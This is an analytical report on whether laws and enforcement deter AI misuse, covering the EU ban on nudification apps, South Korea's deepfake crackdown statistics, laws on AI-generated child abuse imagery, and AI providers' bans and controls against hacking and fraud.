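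Users break the ban only if they intend to make the prohibited material. Someone who edits a landscape with the same poorly safeguarded program does not break it, and neither does someone who generates a prohibited image by accident.

Many of the pictures that caused the Grok scandal would fall outside the ban. The regulation exempts realistic images of partly undressed people if they show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so it generally allows a picture of someone in a bikini. Exposed buttocks and breasts count as intimate parts, so very small or transparent clothing could make an image illegal. Other laws may still apply to images outside the ban.

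The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* explains that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the rules, and that individuals can complain or go to court. A fine of this size is a serious threat to xAI, but not to an operator nobody can identify. If the chance of collecting €35 million from such an operator is one in 10,000, the expected penalty is €3,500.

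### The day the ban began

Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. About a sixth of their 38 million visits in October had come from the EU. One day is far too short to judge enforcement, but most operators had not blocked European visitors even though the regulation, with its heavy fines, had been public since July.

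Some enforcement bodies were not ready either. Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, said that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban. Ireland's AI office was only five months old, although it has a central role because many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, had concluded that the Netherlands already had enough legal grounds to act against online sexual violence. If so, a new prohibition will change little unless governments also provide investigators.

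The Commission started with companies that would respond to its questions. On the first day, it asked Google and Apple about undressing apps in their stores, Google about its search results, and Meta about its services. It used the Digital Services Act, a separate law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. These companies can reduce traffic to undressing services even if no one has identified the operators.

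An undressing site that loses access to one hosted model can switch to another or run a copy itself. An audit by the research group AI Forensics found that only 3% of the image tools it examined on Hugging Face moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. At least two of the sites in Indicator's December test sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, the name of an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

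Regulators will also need a lawful way to collect evidence. Indicator tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, because using a real person's photograph could have caused harm. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This does not prove that the sites would undress a real person without consent. But their main safeguard was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had permission, and the regulation calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to the sites' systems or a legal way to test them with donated photographs.

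NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one of the ten leading sites appeared to have gone offline. That site was governed by Estonian law, so European authorities may have been able to reach its operator more easily, but it may have closed for another reason.

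## South Korea's punishment of making, keeping and viewing sexual deepfakes

South Korean law goes further than the Take It Down Act by punishing people who make, keep or watch sexual deepfakes in private. Police there arrested 1,438 people for deepfake offences in twelve months. If enforcing a law against AI misuse deters people, the effect should be easier to see there than in the United States, where prosecutions are still rare. Recorded deepfake offences fell by about a quarter in 2026, but the number of deepfake videos sent to the country's media regulator rose.

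### The Telegram scandal

In August 2024, South Korean journalists and volunteers uncovered many Telegram chat rooms where people shared sexual deepfakes, often of women they knew. According to Michigan Public's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*, members took photographs from women's social media accounts, or secretly photographed women at home or at school, and altered the images with AI. Some rooms had thousands of members, and people could find them by searching for terms such as "humiliation room". *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025) traces the public alarm to a case at Seoul National University earlier that year, followed in August by one at Inha University and others among schoolchildren.

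Police began a crackdown on 28 August. They also opened their first investigation of Telegram, for possibly aiding the crimes.

At the time, the law covered fake sexual images only if someone had made them "for the purpose of dissemination", so a suspect could say he had made them for himself. The police "arrest rate" for these offences, the share of recorded cases that police clear by finding a suspect, was 48% in 2023, far lower than for other digital sex crimes. Even when a case reached court, about half of defendants received suspended sentences, according to an analysis by the broadcaster MBC.

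### The amendment of October 2024

Two months after the scandal, South Korea changed the law. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a suspect intended to distribute a deepfake, and possessing or viewing one is now punishable, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*.

The new law makes cases much easier to prove. If police find a fake nude of a classmate on a boy's phone, the file may now be enough evidence. Under the old law, they also needed evidence that he meant to share it, such as a message offering it to friends.

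The new law also applies to customers. 김's *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (2026) describes a man in his twenties who offered on social media to turn photographs of customers' acquaintances into sexual videos. Police arrested him and 112 men who had sent him photographs and bought the videos.

Since June 2025, police have also been able to work undercover when the victims are adults (장, 2026, *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*). Before that, they could do so only when the victims were minors.

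### How often police find a suspect

Police have published several counts of deepfake offences, not all of which measure the same thing. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) explains the two definitions used for the crackdown that ran from November 2024 to October 2025. The narrow count covers offences under the law on fake sexual videos, and the broad count adds child sexual exploitation material made or altered with deepfake technology.

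| Period | What police counted | Offences | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sexual deepfakes, under the old law | 180 | – |
| January to late October 2024 | Reports of deepfake sex crimes | 964 | 506 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | Narrow definition | 1,553 | – |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | Broad definition | 1,827 | 1,438 |
| January to October 2025 | Definition not stated | 1,603 | – |
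| January to July 2026 | Definition not stated | – | 419 |
| January to October 2026 | Definition not stated | 1,176 | – |
| 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026 | Fake sexual videos | 1,168 | – |

Police cleared 1,462 of the 1,827 offences in the broad count, or 80%, compared with 48% in 2023. This is a very high rate for an online crime. The figure for computer misuse in England and Wales was a small fraction of 1%, although it counts charges, which come later and are harder to achieve than finding a suspect. An "arrest" in the South Korean figures usually means that police identified and booked someone, and they detained only 72 of the 1,438 people arrested.

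The increase in the clearance rate from 48% to 80% probably overstates how much riskier it has become to publish a deepfake. Many possession cases begin with a suspect whose phone police already have, so police clear the offence almost as soon as they record it. If police record 100 publication cases and clear 48, then record 100 possession cases and clear them all, the overall rate rises to 74%, but the risk to publishers has not changed. The rate also leaves out deepfakes that nobody reports, including those that victims never learn about.

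### The slowdown of October 2024

On 30 October 2024, two months into the crackdown, police said their arrests had slowed deepfake crime. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year* reports that at one point police had received an average of 17.57 reports a day.

Reports of deepfake sex crimes fell steeply after the first month of the crackdown. The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024) gives 812 reports from January to 25 September, 367 of them since the crackdown began. By 25 October the total had reached 964, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024). The second month therefore brought 152 new reports, 59% fewer than the first.

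But police had received fewer than two reports a day from January to late August, and they were still receiving about five a day in the second month of the crackdown. The simplest explanation is that the scandal led many people to look for images of themselves and report what they found, including older images, and that these reports then became less frequent. Arrests may also have frightened some offenders, but a drop in reports after a burst of publicity is weak evidence that they did. The drop also levelled off. Over the following year, police recorded an average of 129 to 152 offences a month, depending on the definition.

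### Half as many arrests in 2026

Arrests seem to have fallen sharply since the 2025 crackdown, when police made 1,438 arrests over twelve months, or about 120 a month. 조's *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속* (2026) cites police National Office of Investigation figures of 419 arrests from January to July 2026, or about 60 a month.

A drop of this size could come from fewer offences, less policing or a change of definition. Suppose police record 150 offences a month and make an arrest for 80% of them, which gives 120 arrests. Arrests would fall to 60 if offences halved and the arrest rate stayed the same, or if offences stayed at 150 and the arrest rate fell to 40%. The published figure would also fall to 60 if officials started counting half of the cases under another heading, even with no change in offending or policing.

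The known difference in definitions is too small to explain the whole drop. The narrow count for 2025 was 15% lower than the broad one, so switching to the narrow count would reduce 120 arrests a month to about 102 if arrests fell in proportion. However, the 419 arrests may leave out cases that police solved without deepfake detection software, because 조's report first links the arrests to police use of that software and then describes them simply as arrests for deepfake crimes.

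Police remained about as active against online sex crime as a whole. They arrested 3,430 people between 17 November 2025 and 31 October 2026, compared with 3,557 in the previous crackdown, which lasted about two weeks longer. They also opened about 243% more undercover investigations, partly because they could now use them in cases with adult victims. But they concentrated on people who run illegal sites, arresting 38 suspected operators and disrupting about 70 sites, so officers may have had less time for individual deepfake cases.

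### Did offences fall?

The offence counts are better evidence than the arrest counts because they depend less on how many suspects police find. Police recorded 1,176 deepfake offences from January to October 2026, down from 1,603 in the same months of 2025. They attribute the drop to tougher punishment and the wider government response.

The 1,176 offences for ten months of 2026 exceed the 1,168 for a longer period that includes those months, so the two totals cannot use the same definition. The 1,603 for ten months of 2025 also exceeds the narrow total for the whole of that year's crackdown. The ten-month figures therefore probably use a broader definition. Among figures that probably share a definition, the broad count fell by 27% and the narrow one by 25%, or by about 21% after allowing for the slightly shorter later period. A change of definition is therefore unlikely to explain the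 fall.

If arrests had fallen only as fast as offences, police would have made about 90 a month in 2026 instead of 60. The gap may mean that the figure of 419 is incomplete, that arrests lag behind reports, or that police gave these cases less attention.

Deterrence plausibly caused some of the fall in offences. Image generators became better and easier to use over this period, which should have increased offending. People could also see police arresting offenders in large numbers, so South Korea met the condition that was missing from the first months of the American law.

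But the fall in 2026 may have other explanations. If the total for January to October 2025 uses the same definition as the broad count, subtracting it from that count leaves 224 offences for November and December 2024, or 112 a month. The monthly average was 160 in the first ten months of 2025 and 118 in the same months of 2026. The 2026 fall would then only have returned the count to about its level just after the amendment. The new offences of possession and viewing may have raised the count in 2025, and police may since have worked through the easiest cases.

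Online sex crime also barely fell overall. Police recorded 4,413 offences in the 2025 crackdown and 4,411 in the next one. Deepfake offences fell, but illegal filming rose from 857 to 1,115 and offences classed as illegal sexual videos rose from 490 to 814. Some offenders may have switched from making fakes to sharing real recordings, or police may have classified similar material differently. The totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right. No other country is closely comparable.

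### Videos, victims and surveys

The media regulator's figures show the opposite trend. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that the regulator received 7,187 sexual deepfake videos for review in 2023, 23,109 in 2024, 15,808 in 2025 and 17,378 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose by 65% between 2025 and 2026.

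Offences can fall while the number of videos rises, because one person can make hundreds. The Star describes a 15-year-old boy who made and distributed 590 deepfake videos of female celebrities. Some videos may also come from people abroad or be reposts of old ones, and better searching would raise the count too. Even so, the regulator's figures cast serious doubt on the claim that the crackdown worked. If fewer people are making deepfakes but more videos are circulating, the harm to victims may not have fallen.

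Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, reports that 3,052 people aged 19 or under sought help from the national support centre for victims in 2025, up from 111 in 2018. These figures cover all digital sex crimes, and they also rise when more victims learn that the centre exists, so they cannot show what effect the amendment had.

Victim surveys could in principle avoid some of these problems because they include unreported crimes. But victims may not know about images made in secret, as *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) warned. That survey, which covered several countries, found that the creation of altered images was the least common form of abuse that respondents reported. South Korea's ban on private making and possession covers the conduct that such surveys are most likely to miss.

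Umbach and colleagues (2024) had earlier surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, including South Korea. About 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8% said they had made, shared or otherwise used it against someone. People in countries with specific laws against it still reported both, and the researchers concluded that the laws were not enough to deter offenders.

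The survey does not support so strong a conclusion. A law may have an effect even if some people still offend, because more might have offended without it. Countries with a larger problem may also be more likely to pass a law, and respondents may hide what they have done, especially where it is illegal. The survey also predates South Korea's 2024 amendment and crackdown, so it provides little evidence about what strong enforcement can achieve.

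### Teenage suspects

Teenagers are most of the people arrested for deepfakes. The Korea Herald reported that they accounted for 895 of the 1,438 arrests in the 2025 crackdown, or about 62%. Their share was 59% in the latest crackdown.

Teenagers made up about half of the people arrested for all online sex crimes in the 2025 crackdown. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* reports that 1,761 of the 3,557 people arrested were teenagers and gives this as 47.6%, but it is 49.5%. The discrepancy is either a small error or an unexplained difference in counting, since a share of 47.6% would require about 1,693 teenagers or a total of about 3,700 arrests.

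Many of these suspects face milder consequences than an adult would. Of the 411 teenagers whom police had arrested for deepfakes by late October 2024, 78 were exempt from criminal punishment because of their age. 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (July 2026) reported that police had caught eight boys who made deepfakes of ten girls at their middle school. Police sent four of the boys to prosecutors and the other four, who were under 14, to a juvenile court.

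Longer sentences would probably deter few schoolboys, judging by the Florida study of young offenders that Nagin reviewed. Being caught could still matter to them, since their parents, teachers and classmates may find out.

The threat of punishment deters people only if they think about the risk. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum in August 2026 that many young people treat deepfakes as entertainment to share with friends, and that many suspects say they did not realise it was a serious offence. If so, they resemble the booter customers who wrongly believed that buying attacks was legal, and a lesson at school might deter more of them than a longer sentence.

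However, suspects have an obvious reason to plead ignorance, and Cho was describing conversations with people the law had failed to deter. Two months earlier, the national police had attributed the fall in offences to a firm public understanding that deepfake crimes always lead to punishment. Both accounts could be true if most teenagers now know the law and police meet the ones who do not, or who say they do not. A general survey of teenagers would be better evidence than either statement.

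Ignorance of the law cannot explain every case. In September 2026, police arrested an officer in Seoul. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that he is accused of spending more than two years making more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew. If the allegation is true, he began before the amendment and continued through both crackdowns, presumably knowing the law better than most people. He may have thought nobody would trace him on Telegram, but police caught him after an undercover investigation.

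### Foreign platforms

Investigators often depend on foreign companies to identify anonymous users. South Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and other platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58%. A response may not contain a name, so the share of requests that helped to identify someone may be lower. Offenders who know which services ignore the police can also switch to them.

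Police can still solve many cases without a platform's help because the victim already suspects someone. 이데일리's *디지털 성범죄 가해자 42%가 ‘전 애인’…친밀관계 성폭력 ‘경고등’* (2026) reports government data showing that former partners made up 42% of perpetrators in cases of illegal filming and fake sexual videos. This may help explain how police cleared 80% of deepfake offences even though so many requests for data failed. It also suggests that someone who targets a former girlfriend or a classmate is much more likely to be arrested than a stranger who makes fakes of celebrities.

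Removing the images is harder still. Kim Byung-joon of the media regulator said at the August forum that foreign sites rarely comply with its requests and that it cannot in practice force them to. The regulator can ask South Korean internet providers to block a page, but the original stays online abroad. Police hope the removal duty in the Take It Down Act will help, and they plan to ask companies that host sites under investigation to delete victims' videos.

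Cho also wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, which it was invited to do in 2023 but has not done. Membership would give investigators the same formal route to foreign evidence that American and French authorities used against a deepfake site in June 2026. It could make arrest more likely for people whom police now fail to identify, though it would not bind countries outside the treaty or make every company respond faster.

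## AI-generated images of child sexual abuse

Many countries have punished the possession of child sexual abuse images for decades, while South Korea began punishing the private possession of sexual deepfakes of adults in 2024. Police give cases involving child abuse images priority, and condemnation is close to universal. If law and norms can keep any kind of AI misuse rare, they should be able to keep AI-generated images of child sexual abuse rare. Police have made arrests and courts have imposed prison terms, but most counts of these images still rose in 2025. The counts depend heavily on who is looking for the images, so they cannot show how many images people would make without the ban.

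### British law and the offence for image generators

Britain had outlawed these images before modern image generators existed. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which look like photographs but may be made on a computer, and a 2009 law covers other images, such as drawings. Making, possessing or sharing an AI-generated abuse image is therefore a crime even if the child does not exist.

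Prosecutors have used existing law against people who make these images with AI. Hugh Nelson, who altered photographs of real children, was sentenced to 18 years in prison, according to the CPS's *Man who used AI technology to create child sexual abuse images jailed*. He pleaded guilty to 16 charges and had also encouraged people online to rape children, so his sentence does not show what a court would impose for AI images alone.

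Some offenders adapt ordinary image models to produce abuse images, and sell the adapted models to others. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says that existing law did not prohibit these models. It also says that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, had found a page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

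Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything designed or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse, including a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. People who had no reason to suspect what they possessed have a defence, and so do investigators. Possession alone is enough for a charge, so the offence is stricter than Britain's law on hacking tools, under which prosecutors must show what the person intended or believed. The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who adapt a model for this purpose.

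The official text still marked section 72 as not in force in late July 2026. According to a barrister's outline of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Act became law on 29 April, and many of its offences still had no start date after a second group took effect on 29 June. Prosecutors cannot charge anyone for conduct that predates the section 72 offence, so convictions under it cannot explain any change in the 2025 figures.

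### Private possession in the United States

American law treats images of real children differently from images of invented ones. Four Supreme Court decisions set the limits.

| Decision | Material | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | Obscene films kept at home | The state cannot punish private possession |
| *New York v. Ferber* (1982) | Sexual images of real children | States can ban their sale, even if they are not obscene |
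| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | The same images, kept at home | States can punish possession |
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Images made without real children, obscene or not | Congress cannot ban the whole category |

In 2003 Congress responded with a narrower law on obscene images of minors, which applies even if the minor does not exist. Broadly, material is obscene if it is sexual, patently offensive by community standards and without serious value.

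Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Steven Anderegg under this law with using Stable Diffusion to produce images, distributing them, sending them to a child under 16 and possessing at least one. They concede that the images show no real child. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge because *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene material at home and the exception in *Osborne* rests on the harm to the children in the pictures.

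The government argued that generated images could help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal and sustain the market for real images. It also said that investigators can no longer reliably tell generated images from real ones. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that they were bound by that ruling. Two of the three judges added that they would welcome new guidance, since generated images were far less realistic then.

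The decision is narrow. Anderegg still faces the other three charges, and the ruling does not protect altered photographs of real children. Other courts have allowed related prosecutions. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, another appeals court rejected a challenge involving obscene anime images, although the defendant was charged with receiving them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*, a jury convicted an Ohio man of receiving and possessing AI-generated images after a judge rejected his constitutional objection.

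Losing the possession charge could still weaken deterrence, because possession is often the easiest offence to prove, as South Korea's experience suggests. But any charge also depends on someone discovering the offence. Anderegg allegedly ran the model on his own laptop, where no AI provider could see what he made. Police traced him because Meta, Instagram's owner, reported images he had allegedly sent to a child.

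### Operation Cumberland

In February 2025 a case against one seller led to 25 arrests. Danish police had arrested a man who sold AI-generated abuse images through a subscription website. They then identified 273 subscribers in 19 countries and alerted the police there, according to the Australian Federal Police statement *Operation Cumberland* (2025). Janofsky reports in *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* that officers also searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices.

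Payment records seem to have helped investigators. The Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others* reports that a suspect in Bosnia and Herzegovina had reached a site that took subscriptions through PayPal. The Council presents the operation as an example of how the Budapest Convention helps investigators obtain account and payment data from abroad. But Europol, the European Union's police agency, said that a lack of national laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse had made the investigation "exceptionally challenging", according to the BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse*.

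The 25 arrests equal about 9% of the subscribers identified, and police expected to make more. Booter customers face a much lower risk of arrest, but the 9% figure covers only customers of a seller whom police had already caught. Europol also planned warning letters, home visits and an online campaign aimed at buyers, much as police have done with booters.

AI misuse was a minor part of a later Europol operation. The OCCRP's *Seven-Country Operation Nets 28 Child Abuse Suspects* (2026) reports that police in seven countries arrested 28 people and rescued three children, and that one suspect had allegedly used AI to make illegal material.

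### How one seller saw the risk

A Danish judgment records what an offender thought about the law, which is rare. The district court in Randers (Retten i Randers, 2025) tried a man who was probably the main suspect in Operation Cumberland. He had sold AI-generated images by subscription, and prosecutors filed the charges in November 2024, the same month Janofsky gives for the suspect's arrest.

In April 2023 the man wrote in a chat that he doubted the police in his country would care, but that he expected them to detain him if he showed them the images. That July he wrote that he would be in jail within 12 months anyway. He told the court he had believed the images were legal because they showed no real children. The judges found that he had at least realised the images might be illegal and had carried on.

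The July message may have been bravado, but it suggests that he thought punishment was likely. He earned at least €3,329 in about eight months, so in Becker's terms most of his gain was probably not money. A higher chance of arrest might have had little effect on him. He also said that he had created his website because others had excluded him for the kind of images he made, so when those websites enforced a norm, he moved elsewhere.

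The district court sentenced him to 15 months and suspended 12 of them. In June 2025 an appeal court increased the sentence to 18 months and suspended none of it.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The increase shown by the IWF's figures for 2025 varies greatly with the unit counted. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the combined number of images and videos. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports, and The Christian Institute's *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase* (2026) gives the number of videos. The approximate figures for 2024 and the row for still images are calculated from these numbers.

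| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-generated images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Still images only | about 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

The very large percentage increase in videos is measured from a base of only 13. Video generators improved quickly in 2025, and some offenders may have switched from making still images to making videos. If so, the 35% fall in still images is not a sign of deterrence.

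One prolific offender can also change the totals. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that its figures do not represent unique children, because some creators make large sets showing the same child. The man convicted in Randers possessed 36,209 AI-generated images, including duplicates, which is more than four times the number of AI-generated images and videos that the IWF identified in all of 2025. The IWF's count therefore covers only a small part of what exists.

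AI-generated material is still a small share of what the IWF finds. The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* counts 311,610 reports confirmed as containing or leading to abuse material, and the 491 AI-related reports make up about 0.16% of these. The share is larger for video, at about 5% of the 63,682 abuse videos the IWF confirmed that year. Both shares may be too low, because analysts can mistake a realistic generated image for a photograph.

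CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives figures from Report Remove, a service that lets children ask for images of themselves to be taken offline. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these fakes may not involve AI, and reports also rise when more children hear about the service.

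### Reports to the National Center

US federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it does not require them to search for it. The number of reports therefore depends on which companies search and how thoroughly.

The Center received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate abuse images, according to figures cited by Medeiros and colleagues. The reports cover attempts that a company noticed, some of which presumably failed. A provider that improves its filters will report more attempts even if its users behave no worse.

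The Center's total for all reports connected with AI is far larger. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the total had passed one million in 2025, up from 67,000 the year before, and that the vast majority came from Amazon. The company had scanned material it collected to train AI models and found known abuse images in it. Attempts by users to generate images made up roughly 3% of the total.

Both organisations also miss most private use, because a person who runs a model at home and shares nothing does not trigger a report. Their figures are therefore most complete for hosted services.

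### Whether the ban makes this misuse rarer

This trade operates much less openly than the trade in sexual deepfakes of adults, which is the best sign that prohibition has an effect. The leading undressing sites attract tens of millions of visits a month, many from ordinary search results. The Danish seller had a few hundred known subscribers, and other websites had turned him away. Mainstream companies also risk prosecution if they knowingly host material like his.

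This comparison is limited because demand for sexual images of adults is probably much greater, and no count includes offenders who hide well. The IWF has also found AI-generated abuse material on AI companion sites and in adverts on mainstream social media. A useful comparison group would need a country with the same access to image generators, no ban and a reliable count, and there is none. The ban has probably kept many casual users and legitimate businesses away, but it did not prevent rapid growth in AI-generated videos.

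It is also unclear how the number of generated images affects abuse of real children. The Danish defendant argued that his images kept people away from real ones, but the court found no evidence for this. The Seventh Circuit's review of research on whether such material leads people to commit abuse was also inconclusive. But images that use a real child's likeness harm that child directly, and offenders use generated images for grooming and blackmail.

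### Warning messages

There is better evidence for a cheaper measure, warning people when they search for abuse images. In late 2013 Google and Microsoft began blocking results for such searches, and Google displayed warnings on more than 13,000 search terms. A 2015 study by Chad Steel found that these searches then fell by 67% in a year on the two companies' search engines. There was no comparable fall on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not taken similar steps. A general decline in interest is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the blocking, and some people may have searched elsewhere.

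Jeremy Prichard and colleagues tested warning messages in a randomised trial published in 2022. They set up a fake website that appeared to offer "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for abuse images. The 419 people who tried to enter saw either no warning or one of four messages, two about harm and two about the law and the risk of being traced. The messages about the law and tracing discouraged the most people. This fits the wider finding that the perceived chance of being caught matters. The trial is stronger evidence than the results of police adverts about booters because it randomly assigned who saw which message. However, someone looking for legal pornography may be easier to put off than someone determined to find images of abuse.

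In a later trial, which began in March 2022, Pornhub responded to British users' searches for abuse material itself with a warning and a chatbot that directed them to a confidential helpline. Researchers at the University of Tasmania found that these searches declined during the trial, and that in 82% of sessions with a warning the user did not search for such material again. The trial had no comparison group without warnings, so some of those users might have stopped anyway.

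It is unclear whether any AI provider has run a similar trial. A company with a hosted model could refuse every request for abuse images, show a random half of those users a warning about the law, and compare how many in each group tried again. It would also need to check whether those who stopped had moved to another model.

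## Hosted AI models used for hacking and fraud

The provider of a hosted AI model handles every request, whereas Fortra can't see what someone does with a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike, so deterrence by denial should work here if it works against any kind of AI misuse. The evidence so far suggests that providers' controls frustrate beginners and people with low-profit schemes much more than they frustrate determined groups, some of which run their attacks on stolen accounts.

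### What a provider can do

Refusals work best when a request is plainly harmful. They are less useful against fraud, because many of a scammer's requests are ones that honest people also make. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to translate messages, write dating profiles and draft staff announcements.

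Providers can use logs to detect misuse that isn't apparent from a single request. A request for a love letter is unremarkable, but if a group of linked accounts is used to write love letters, mock up cryptocurrency trading screens and forge legal notices, the people behind it are probably running a scam. OpenAI investigated one such network after a tip from WhatsApp, then banned the accounts and shared information with other companies and the authorities. Judging by the scammers' own messages, the network may have contacted hundreds of people, and some victims lost thousands of dollars.

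Some of the people typing those messages may have had no choice. Their conversations mentioned debts, detention and escape attempts, which fits reports that gangs in the region traffic workers and force them to run scams. Captive workers cannot decide to stop, so the threat of prosecution would do little to deter them. Closing the accounts at least slows the gangs holding them.

Providers can also check who their customers are, for example by asking for a phone number, payment card or identity document, but offenders find ways around these checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes propagandists who used foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and reached the company's Claude models through intermediaries.

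AI providers can mostly choose whether to report misuse to the authorities, except for child sexual abuse material. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of such material in the first half of 2026, mostly about known images that its software recognised. US law has no comparable general requirement for providers to report customers they catch hacking.

### Vetted access

A provider can also reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for customers it has checked. A security company that needs to test its clients' networks might prove its identity and explain its work, then get a version of the model that refuses less. OpenAI's plan to limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers is an example.

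Criminals obtained Cobalt Strike even though Fortra also vets its customers. Cobalt Strike customers receive a program that someone can copy, while customers of a hosted model receive only its answers. Criminals could still steal a vetted customer's login, but the provider could cancel it once someone noticed the theft.

Some evidence suggests that stronger controls keep criminals away from the best models. In the hacking operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the offenders used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. One Russian-speaking extortionist tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none worked.

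This is encouraging but hard to interpret. Criminals may have avoided the stronger models because of the safeguards, because cheaper models were good enough, or because the stronger ones were available for less of the period. Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its newest products are safe.

### Bans and people who come back

The number of bans has risen very quickly. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the figures for January to June 2026. Anthropic published the figures for the previous six months in January.

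| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |

These totals are a poor measure of crime because they cover every breach of Anthropic's terms, including use from countries where it does not offer its services. A nearly eightfold rise could reflect more users, better detection, a campaign against resellers or more misuse.

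Hacking probably accounts for a tiny share of the accounts that Anthropic bans. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of these accounts were used to write malware or other attack tools. The study may not include every such ban, but even ten times as many would be less than 1% of those Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 alone.

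Anthropic also bans some people by mistake. About 3% of appeals succeeded in the second half of 2025 and 11% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have made more errors as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. Most banned users never appealed, and some of them may also have been innocent.

A ban deters someone only if replacing the account is expensive or difficult. Suppose an offender loses one account a week and spends $50 on each replacement. If he makes $300 a week from a small scheme, he loses a sixth of his income. The cost would be trivial for the extortionist who wanted Anthropic's unreleased model and sought at least $1.5 million from one victim.

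Some banned users return. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, includes a case of "recidivist" activity by the propaganda operation Storm-2035. In October OpenAI described another returning operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. By February 2026 OpenAI was warning that offenders may use different models at different stages, so a ban by one company may remove only one of their tools.

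This evidence on returning users consists of individual cases, all involving propaganda. No provider seems to publish the share of banned hackers or fraudsters who come back. Providers cannot count the returning users they fail to recognise, but even a minimum estimate of that share would be more informative than the number of bans.

### What people say on criminal forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), the widest study of how ordinary cybercriminals use AI, found much less change than many people had feared. The researchers searched a Cambridge database of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels.

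The researchers searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting an AI model write it). This left 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They read 3,202 of these closely. About 600 came from random samples, half of them spread across topics, and an AI model selected the rest as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

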